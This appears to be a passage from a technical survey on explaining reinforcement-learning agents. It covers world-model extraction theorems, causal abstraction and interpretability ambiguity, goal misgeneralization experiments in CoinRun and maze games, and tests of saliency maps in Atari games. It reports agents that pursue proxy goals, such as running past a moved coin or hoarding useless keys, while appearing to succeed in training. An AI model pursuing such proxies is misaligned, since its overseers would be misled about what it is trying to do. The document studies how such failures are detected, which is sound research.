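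A small case shows how choices can reveal a causal effect. A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment gains 1 if the patient has a disease and loses 1 if not. We want to find p, the probability that a patient has the disease after someone exposes them to a chemical. We tell the doctor that with probability q someone exposed the patient, and that otherwise someone made sure the patient was healthy. The average gain from treating is

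q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1,

so a good doctor starts treating when q passes 1/(2p). If the doctor switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. Now suppose that 90 per cent of exposed people in ordinary medical records have the disease, partly because exposure and disease share another cause. A doctor who relied on that correlation would switch at q = 0.556 and make losing decisions between there and 0.625. To avoid those losses, the doctor needs the causal effect.

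Richens and Everitt use such switching points to recover the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect utility. This works for almost all problems of this type, and the exceptions are finely tuned. If the agent falls short of the best possible utility by a small amount δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links.

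The theorem does not cover most of the agents discussed so far, because it assumes that the decision does not affect the environment variables that matter for utility, and a robot's actions plainly do. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. For safety I would worry more about the other premise, that the agent copes with every such shift. An agent that does so has no goal misgeneralization left to find, while policy B fails the first time someone moves the coin, so the theorem does not apply to it.

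### Reading a transition probability off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the many shifts with many goals, and their agents do change the world by acting. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and acts without randomness. Someone hands it a goal made up of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

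|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

To see how the extraction works, take the coin out of the corridor and make the floor slippery. A right move from cell 3 now reaches cell 4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A questioner who doesn't know this number gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- Move right first. Then make ten right moves from cell 3, of which at most k succeed.
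- Move left first. Then make ten right moves from cell 3, of which more than k succeed.

The agent cannot influence how many of the ten attempts succeed, so the best it can do is pick the likelier option. Its first move shows which one it picked. The questioner raises k until the agent's choice changes.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | First move of the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
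| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | left |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | left |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | right |

The agent switches at k = 3, so the procedure's estimate is (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25. These goals have a depth of 21, for which the bound allows an error of 0.145 even with a perfect agent. A less competent agent, with δ = 0.4, may already move right at k = 2, because 0.383 is more than 60 per cent of 0.617. The estimate would then be 0.15. Longer goals reduce the error, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the full set of transition probabilities.

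Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy is compatible with any value of any given transition probability, so the policy gives no information about that probability. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, and if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal.

The bound is also loose for rare events. If a move has a one in a thousand chance of ending in an accident, the bound for goals of depth 21 allows an error of about one in a hundred, ten times the true probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem without having learned the transitions that a safety inspector may care about most.

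Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but a simplified procedure still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. These agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit learned model. The procedure succeeded in recovering that model from their choices alone, but the experiment did not test whether a network trained without a model contains one.

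### Random agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that choose randomly among actions and to agents that see only part of their surroundings, both of which are common. The questioner now looks for the value of k at which the more probable first move changes. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but δ must be below ½, because an agent allowed a larger δ can answer every question by tossing a coin and reveal nothing.

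Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the slippery corridor, the questioner could offer the agent a choice between one successful move, with probability 0.3, and s failures in a row, with probability 0.7ˢ. Since 0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.7⁴ = 0.240, an optimal agent chooses the failures at s = 3 and the single success at s = 4. From those two choices, the questioner can infer that the probability of a successful move is between 0.276 and 0.318.

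Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states applies even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that it holds because the goals refer to the real states and there is no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts. The agent only has to judge correctly at the first step which option is more likely, and it may achieve the goal without ever detecting that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. The result might also be false if there were a penalty for taking too long, which most reinforcement learning includes as a discount factor.

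### What the recovered model leaves open

Richens and colleagues write that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. "Encodes" here means that the policy determines the transition probabilities. An enormous table listing the best first move for every possible goal would satisfy the theorem, and the procedure would recover 0.25 from it as before. But no entry contains that probability, and looking up a move does not use one. A neural network might work like the table, or it might contain a distinct model and run it before acting, and these two networks could give identical answers to every question. Only experiments on the network itself can distinguish them, such as those on a Sokoban-playing network that had a partial model of its game's transitions.

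The theorem also takes the agent's goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure infers the world model from a policy and a goal, so it can't also test whether the agent has that goal.

The procedure can fail when applied to policy B. B always moves right, including at the first question, k = 1, so the procedure gives a probability of 0.05 however slippery the floor is. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the error, so the questioner would have to know already whether B was trying to do what it was told.

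The procedure can support claims about what actions will cause. Action influence models support the same kind of claim, but researchers have to fit them to logs and choose the variables themselves. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a model from a capable agent in domains they don't yet know how to model, and use it to check whether plans are safe. This could be very useful, provided someone has first established that the agent is competent at the goals used to query it.

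### When a causal model truly describes a network

To tell whether a network contains a model as a working part, researchers need a standard for when a simple description of the network is true. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers one as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The framework treats the network as a detailed causal model and the proposed algorithm as a simpler one (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). A map, usually written τ, translates patterns of activations into values of the algorithm's variables.

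The description is true if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm:

τ(network after the intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention.

Suppose someone proposes that a corridor agent works out which side the coin is on, g, and then moves that way, and that a certain group of neurons represents g. As in the earlier corridor test, the researcher copies those neurons' activations from a picture with the coin on the left into a run with it on the right. Changing g from right to left in the proposed algorithm makes the agent move left. If the network also moves left after the swap, the algorithm and the network agree. The share of such swaps on which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, and a perfect description scores 1. For large networks, researchers usually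 accept approximate agreement.

This test is much stricter than predicting the next action. The rule "towards the coin" fits all of policy B's moves in training, but it would fail the swap.

### How many descriptions fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such a strict test leaves only one correct description, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

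They searched in two directions. The first search started from the network and looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. It found 85, and each circuit had on average about 536 consistent readings of what its neurons compute. The second search started from just two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where either would score a perfect 1 on swaps. It found 159, with some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

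As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. This fits the world-model theorems, in which fewer models are compatible with the behaviour of a more capable agent.

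Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, it need not matter if several explanations pass, as long as they let people predict and control the network. That view is reasonable for XOR, because there are only four clean inputs and every explanation gets them right. But an agent in the world will meet inputs that nobody tested. If two accounts fit all the tests but disagree about what happens when the coin moves, a safety claim about the move depends on which account is right.

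One reply is to demand more interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the problem as one of statistical identifiability, meaning whether unlimited evidence could single out one answer. Suppose a network has two parallel pathways, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit containing just one of them, whichever it is, passes the usual test. Adding interventions on single components removes this ambiguity. An account that includes only the first pathway predicts that disabling it will stop the behaviour, but the second pathway keeps the behaviour going.

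The choice of map raises a separate difficulty that more interventions alone do not solve. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if the map τ may be arbitrarily complicated, because researchers can then match a network to almost any algorithm. Its experiments reached over 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights, which had not learned anything, so the match came from the map.

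Researchers often respond by allowing only linear maps, which can do little of the computing themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear representations, so a linear search could miss a real mechanism. A high score therefore means little until one knows which maps the researchers allowed. Running the same search on an untrained network is a good control.

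These results come mostly from toy networks, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found similar ambiguity in three small pretrained language models. The models answered two-step questions. In one, the intermediate step was Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the answer was Scar, its villain. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and overwrote their activations with those from the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that in 17 of 28 such cases, two subsets that shared no neurons were each enough to change the preference. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the threshold between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

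Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why zeroing neurons is not enough to establish that they store an answer. In questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied from one question to the next. The model's preference depended on the neurons being active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular city.

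## Experiments that moved the reward after training

Policies A and B in the corridor look the same until someone moves the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran that test on agents that had learned to play video games from pixels. In their main game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The rest of the level varied widely across 100,000 levels generated by a program, and the agent trained for 200 million time steps.

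### Running past the coin

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Agents trained from other random seeds did the same.

The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether it is seeking them, because a coin often lies on its way. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a policy would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had some effect on them. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that the effect is small. Its trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a blind rule that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent.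 The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

A correct environment causal model of CoinRun would explain a move to the right in training by the coin on the right and the reward for touching it. As with policy B in the corridor, this explanation is true of the game but wrong about the agent, which would have moved right anyway. The model would have no arrow from the end of the level to the reward, because reaching the end brings no reward. A more accurate graph would therefore not explain this agent any better, since it would still leave out what the agent's behaviour tracks.

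Langosco and colleagues also give a formula for inferring an agent's objective R from its path τ:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R).

Here η(R) is the prior probability of objective R, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that objective would take path τ. Suppose an agent in the corridor makes the move that advances its objective with probability 0.9. With the coin in cell 5, two right moves from cell 3 have probability 0.9² = 0.81 whether the objective is to reach the coin or to reach cell 5, so the odds between the two objectives stay at their prior value however many such episodes we watch. With the coin in cell 1, the same two moves have probability 0.81 under "reach cell 5" and 0.1² = 0.01 under "reach the coin", so seeing them once shifts the odds by a factor of 81 toward "reach cell 5".

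"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The policy must earn little reward after the distribution shift, and its paths must be more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of "devices", which are policies with no objective. The paper tests this definition only on artificial paths in a small grid, and it acknowledges that in large environments the calculation is intractable and a sensible prior is hard to choose. The claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal is based on watching it play.

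### How much variety the training needs

The failure was easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. Performance improved greatly at 2 per cent and continued to improve at higher percentages. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and then trained an agent with the coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level. This agent went for coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

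The 2 per cent threshold does not hold in every environment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three grid worlds in which a mouse could pursue either the intended goal or a *proxy*, a different goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. They varied the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy would reduce the mouse's reward. When the proxy was the corner where the cheese usually lay, ordinary training led to misgeneralisation until that share reached about 10 per cent, as it did in a task with keys and chests. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent it.

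They also prove a result that shows why rare exceptions may not help. If rewards are scaled so that no level is worth more than 1, and a share α of levels separates the goal from the proxy, then a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it can stop at this one whenever α is no larger than ε. In the corridor, if the coin were in cell 1 in 2 per cent of episodes, policy B would still collect it in the other 98 per cent. The theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, because it does not model which of the near-optimal policies training tends to find.

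Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's *regret* is highest, meaning the gap between its reward and the best policy's reward on that level. B's regret is zero when the coin is in cell 5 and highest when it is in cell 1, so this method would keep training B with the coin in cell 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best on any mixture of the same levels.

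In the corner task, all the regret-based methods tested generalised correctly when 1 per cent of training levels were separating levels, while ordinary training failed. Some of these methods also failed when the share was smaller. In the task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret poorly. The guarantee covers only levels that the trainer can generate and reward correctly, so it does not cover a shift that nobody can simulate.

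One of their maps shows that misgeneralisation can be partial. In a single maze, they kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and tried the cheese in 122 positions. With better training methods and larger shares of separating levels, the mouse fetched the cheese from more positions. An agent that succeeds with the cheese in one new position may therefore fail with it in another.

### The actor and the critic

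The CoinRun agents have two outputs. The *actor* chooses the actions, and the *critic* estimates the future reward. During training, the algorithm compares the reward received with the critic's estimate and makes actions more likely if they did better than expected. After training, the critic plays no part in choosing actions, but people might still look for the agent's goal there because the critic gives each situation a numerical value.

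*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a test of the critic on 950 images, in which its estimate did not depend on the coin and was highest at the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor passed through it in all 114 cases. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, so "move right" describes the actor better than "get to the wall", the goal that the critic's estimates suggest.

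The corridor suggests why the critic and the actor might rely on different cues. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the coin in cell 5, the value of being in cell 4 is 1 and the value of being in cell 3 is 0.9. The critic has to distinguish these cells to estimate their values correctly, but the actor doesn't, because the best action in both is to go right. In CoinRun, the wall comes into view shortly before the reward arrives, so it is useful for predicting reward but unnecessary for choosing a direction.

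In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found a similar division of labour in the family of games that CoinRun belongs to. They gave the actor and the critic separate networks and compared the information each extracted with what a shared network extracted. Information about which situations follow one another fell by 96 per cent in the actor and rose by 324 per cent in the critic. Information identifying the particular training level also fell in the actor and rose in the critic.

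Langosco and colleagues trained agents that shared most of their network between actor and critic, so these measurements do not apply directly to them. Finding a feature in the shared part of such a network does not show whether the actor or the critic uses it, because it is available to both.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had earlier analysed the critic of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. Its method looks for directions in activation space, each a fixed weighted combination of activations, and calculates how much each one contributes to the critic's estimate. One direction clearly responded to coins, and coins appeared to raise the estimate. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post on the first version of the CoinRun study, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran the same agent on levels with moved coins. But the agent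 went past the coins to the end of the level, just as their own agents did.

They then repeated the analysis on levels where the coin had been moved. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate, and no direction picked out coins regardless of what was around them. Jacob Hilton objected in the comments that they had used these levels both to choose the important directions and to score them. A coin direction might still have contributed to the estimate, but too weakly to be selected. They could have tested this by choosing the directions on ordinary levels and scoring them on the levels with moved coins. Hilton added that the levels with moved coins came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change. Even if the coin's contribution did drop, the network might have detected the moved coin less strongly, or the critic might have given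 the detection less weight.

These objections undermine the claim that the critic had stopped responding to coins. They do not cast doubt on the agent's behaviour, because one can see it run past a coin without an attribution method, and Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. The images and the permeable wall come from a later version of the study and do not depend on choosing directions.

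In that later version, Langosco and colleagues are also cautious about their attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the critic's estimate. They conclude only that the wall seems to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

### Corners, keys and companions

Langosco and colleagues repeated the experiment in mazes. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even when the corner was already an unreliable guide. The network may still have had information about the cheese, since later work on a similar maze agent found channels that track it.

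In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. The training never separated colour from shape, so neither choice is a mistake by its standard.

The variant with keys and chests poses a greater problem for causal explanations. The agent needs a key to open each chest and is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels reversed that ratio. In testing, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

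Here the proxy is a cause of the reward. An action influence model would explain each pick-up by the chain from key to chest to reward, which correctly describes what keys are for. This explanation would seem confirmed throughout training, when keys were scarce and every key was useful. But the agent also picks up surplus keys, which shows that it collects keys whether or not they lead to a reward.

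A companion page to *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that learned to follow another player as a proxy for visiting several places in the right order. It trained beside an expert bot that always used the right order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that used the worst possible order, the agent followed that bot too. It scored far below a random policy, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving.

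### The same training with a different seed

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to test whether another agent from the same training would have made the same choice between the gem and the line. They first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent with no preference would often have gone for the gem because it was the only object in view, so the 89 per cent figure is weak evidence for a preference for colour.

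Researchers built a simpler maze in which the line and the gem were always visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, even though all 100 had learned the same task by the same procedure.

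The explanation they propose has to do with how the network receives colours. A picture arrives as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those two channels. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line |
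| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |

An agent that relies on the green channel gets the same input from the green line as it got from its training goal, so it goes to the line. An agent that relies on the red channel gets no input from the green line, so it goes to the gem. The apparent choice between colour and shape may therefore depend on which channel the network happened to use, and nothing in the training favours either channel.

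The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Among 100 agents trained on a black background, the preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line. One result, in an appendix to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, does not fit. Agents trained on a red line could use only the red channel, in which a yellow line looks identical to a red one. They should therefore have preferred the yellow line to a red gem, but they split about evenly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

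The researchers also trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and gave each agent 11 different choices. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. They found it by searching for oddities, but they tested each choice on 1,000 levels, so its preference is not a statistical accident. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, an inspector would have to train about 1,530 agents for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

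As in the corridor, a single causal model of the environment fits all the agents trained on the same task, so it cannot distinguish those that go for the gem from those that go for the line. By contrast, Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an account of the trained network may be true of one model and false of the next, retrained with a different seed. For example, "This agent finds the goal through its green channel" could be correct for one agent but might not hold for the retrained one.

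An agent's training history can matter as much as its random seed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on one coloured shape and then, in most cases, on a second. They tested 298 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The preferences were fairly orderly. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape mattered more than colour, contrary to the original result with the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network, but Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network. Details such as how visible the objects were may explain the difference.

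Preferences from the first stage also survived the second. Brown and Young model this by giving every feature, such as "red" or "cross", a weight that training adjusts. In the simplest version, all features are equally easy to learn, the weights start at zero, and training raises the weights of the goal's features equally until they add up to a target T. An agent trained on a blue cross ends up with T/2 on "blue" and T/2 on "cross". If it then trains on a red cross, "cross" already supplies half the target, so training splits the other half between the two features, giving T/4 on "red" and 3T/4 on "cross". "Blue" keeps its T/2, so the agent should prefer a blue ring to a red one, although its latest training rewarded only a red object.

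Their full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect another. Fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. The record of what an agent trained on is therefore a third kind of evidence about its policy, alongside a model of the maze and the network's activations. This evidence comes only from small mazes and one training algorithm. Brown and Young also trained each agent from a single seed, so the model could not have learned how much the seed matters.

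### What a moved object can reveal

Moving the coin is an intervention on the world. If the agent takes the same path when only the coin has moved, its path does not depend on the coin's position, at least in levels like those tested. A causal model of the environment helps in designing such a test because it separates what causes the reward from what merely accompanies it, so the test can change one without the other.

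A test can distinguish only between explanations that predict different results. The moved coin ruled out "go to the coin", and the permeable wall ruled out "go to the wall". "Move right" and "move away from the start" both fit the results, and they would predict different behaviour only if someone started the agent in the middle of a level. Once someone has thought of a rival explanation, it is easy to recognise a test that would settle the question, but moving the coin does not show which rival explanations to consider.

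Reading the policy can sometimes suggest which shift to test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree as the policy itself rather than as a surrogate for another model. In a small grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner during training and the lava never moved. A reader could tell from the tree's rules, before any test, that they were enough for this layout but did not amount to finding the goal. When the goal and the lava moved, the agent got stuck, as expected. Getting stuck is a failure of skill more than competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

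The test also leaves open how the network produces the behaviour. An agent that runs past a coin may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it but acted on something else. Recent work on robots has separated these possibilities. The robots learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, but the test is the same. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that after researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, a robot policy still reached for it and closed its gripper on air. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six such policies after swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of them almost always reached for the old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

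π0.5 behaved like a slightly better version of the others, but the part of its network that processes the object's name attended to the object's new position at 6.4 times the average for the picture. Attention alone does not show that the information affects the arm, so Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the action, one at a time. With neither route blocked, the arm succeeded 29 times in 200 on a stricter count. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route, which bypasses the image, raised it to 64. The network was already using the object's current position, but the direct route usually overrode that information and sent the arm to the old place. In the original scenes, where both routes led to the same place, blocking the direct route still left 199 successes in 200.

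## Experiments that edited games to test explanations

Many published explanations of game-playing agents rely on *saliency maps*, which, like the attribution maps from CoinRun, mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. People usually infer a strategy from the map, and that inference needs its own test, even though the map comes from running the policy and so seems like better evidence about it than a model of the game. Several groups have tested these inferences by editing the games.

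### How a saliency map is made

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make their maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. Let I be the current picture, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades around it. The altered picture is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The network processes both pictures. If u(I) is the list of raw scores that the actor gives to the actions, the saliency of the patch is

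S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖².

Repeating this across the screen gives a map for the actor, and doing the same with the critic's estimate gives a second map. The blur is meant to remove information about location. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, gives the network less precise information about where the ball is.

The result is a fact about the network, namely how much its output changed when the patch was blurred. But S is a squared distance, so it does not show which action became more likely or what the network represented the patch as.

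Saliency maps work best when a shortcut has its own place on the screen. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint" pixels to the top of the picture that showed an expert's preferred move, and trained agents that could rely on these hints. Saliency maps helped non-experts spot these agents. An agent playing the game as intended would not need the hints, so a bright patch over them was suspicious in itself.

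### Forty-six claims and three experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined what researchers had concluded from saliency maps. They surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. For all 46, the researchers took a bright region to be something the agent was focusing on, and for 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. They ran a further experiment for only 3. One claim was that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could refute a claim about "misunderstanding".

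They recommend stating each claim in three parts: which objects are bright, what the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the game and check whether the claim holds. They prefer changing the state of the game to changing pixels, because blurring creates images the game could never produce, and a network may respond to those in ways that have little to do with how it plays. They ran their own tests in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object.

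The first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel can be bright on the map, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the patch became fainter when the tunnel moved left and brighter when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position, which counts against the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, though Atrey and colleagues did not measure whether the agent still hit the ball towards the tunnel.

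The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure, although a player doesn't need to read the score. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These edits reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, typically because it died early. So the agent did depend on the displayed score, as its brightness on the map had indicated. But the score stayed about equally bright under every edit, whether the agent was playing well or badly, and the map therefore didn't show how the agent used it.

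The last claim was that enemies become brighter on the maps as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues had formed this impression themselves while watching the maps. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support it. The correlations between distance and brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero.

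Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one. In Amidar, for example, the map suggested that the agent depended on the score, which would have been hard to guess from the rules, but researchers had to edit the game to confirm it.

### Reading the ball from the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen, and a player who misses the ball loses a point. An environment causal model would trace each point to the ball's path and the position of the paddle that has to meet it. Once the opponent has hit the ball, the opponent's paddle no longer affects its path. Importance maps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which is about what a sensible human player would watch.

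In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built an agent with readable rules and found that this picture was misleading. Instead of pixels, the agent receives a list of objects and relations between them, such as vertical distance, and a decision tree picks the action. In Pong, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

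This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996. They suggest that the paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on screen.

A made-up agent shows why the map could not reveal this. Suppose it steers its paddle towards the height

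t = 0.2 × (height of the ball) + 0.8 × (height of the opponent's paddle).

In ordinary play the two heights are almost equal, so t is almost exactly the height of the ball. The same would be true for any other pair of weights that add up to 1. Suppose that blurring an object shifts its apparent height by 5 pixels, and that the network's output is the gap between t and its own paddle. The saliency is then ½ × 1² = 0.5 for the ball, ½ × 4² = 8 for the opponent and ½ × 5² = 12.5 for the agent's own paddle, so all three objects show up on the map. But if the opponent stops at height 60 while the ball travels to height 100, the agent steers for 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68. That is 32 pixels from the ball, and the agent's paddle is only 16 pixels tall, so it misses. The map for an agent with the weights reversed would highlight the same three objects, and only their relative brightness would differ.

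Delfosse and colleagues tested agents by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both their readable agents and ordinary deep networks trained on pixels fell to the level of random play. This is strong evidence that the agents needed to see the opponent, but a network might also fail just because a screen with a missing paddle is unfamiliar.

The frozen opponent in *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) largely avoids this problem. The opponent stays visible but, after returning the ball, stands still until the agent hits the ball back. The source code of Atari games is not public, so the researchers change a game by overwriting its memory while it runs. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, but changing only one of them moves the paddle, because the game overwrites the other at the next step. The researchers therefore had to learn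 some of the game's causal structure before they could test the policy.

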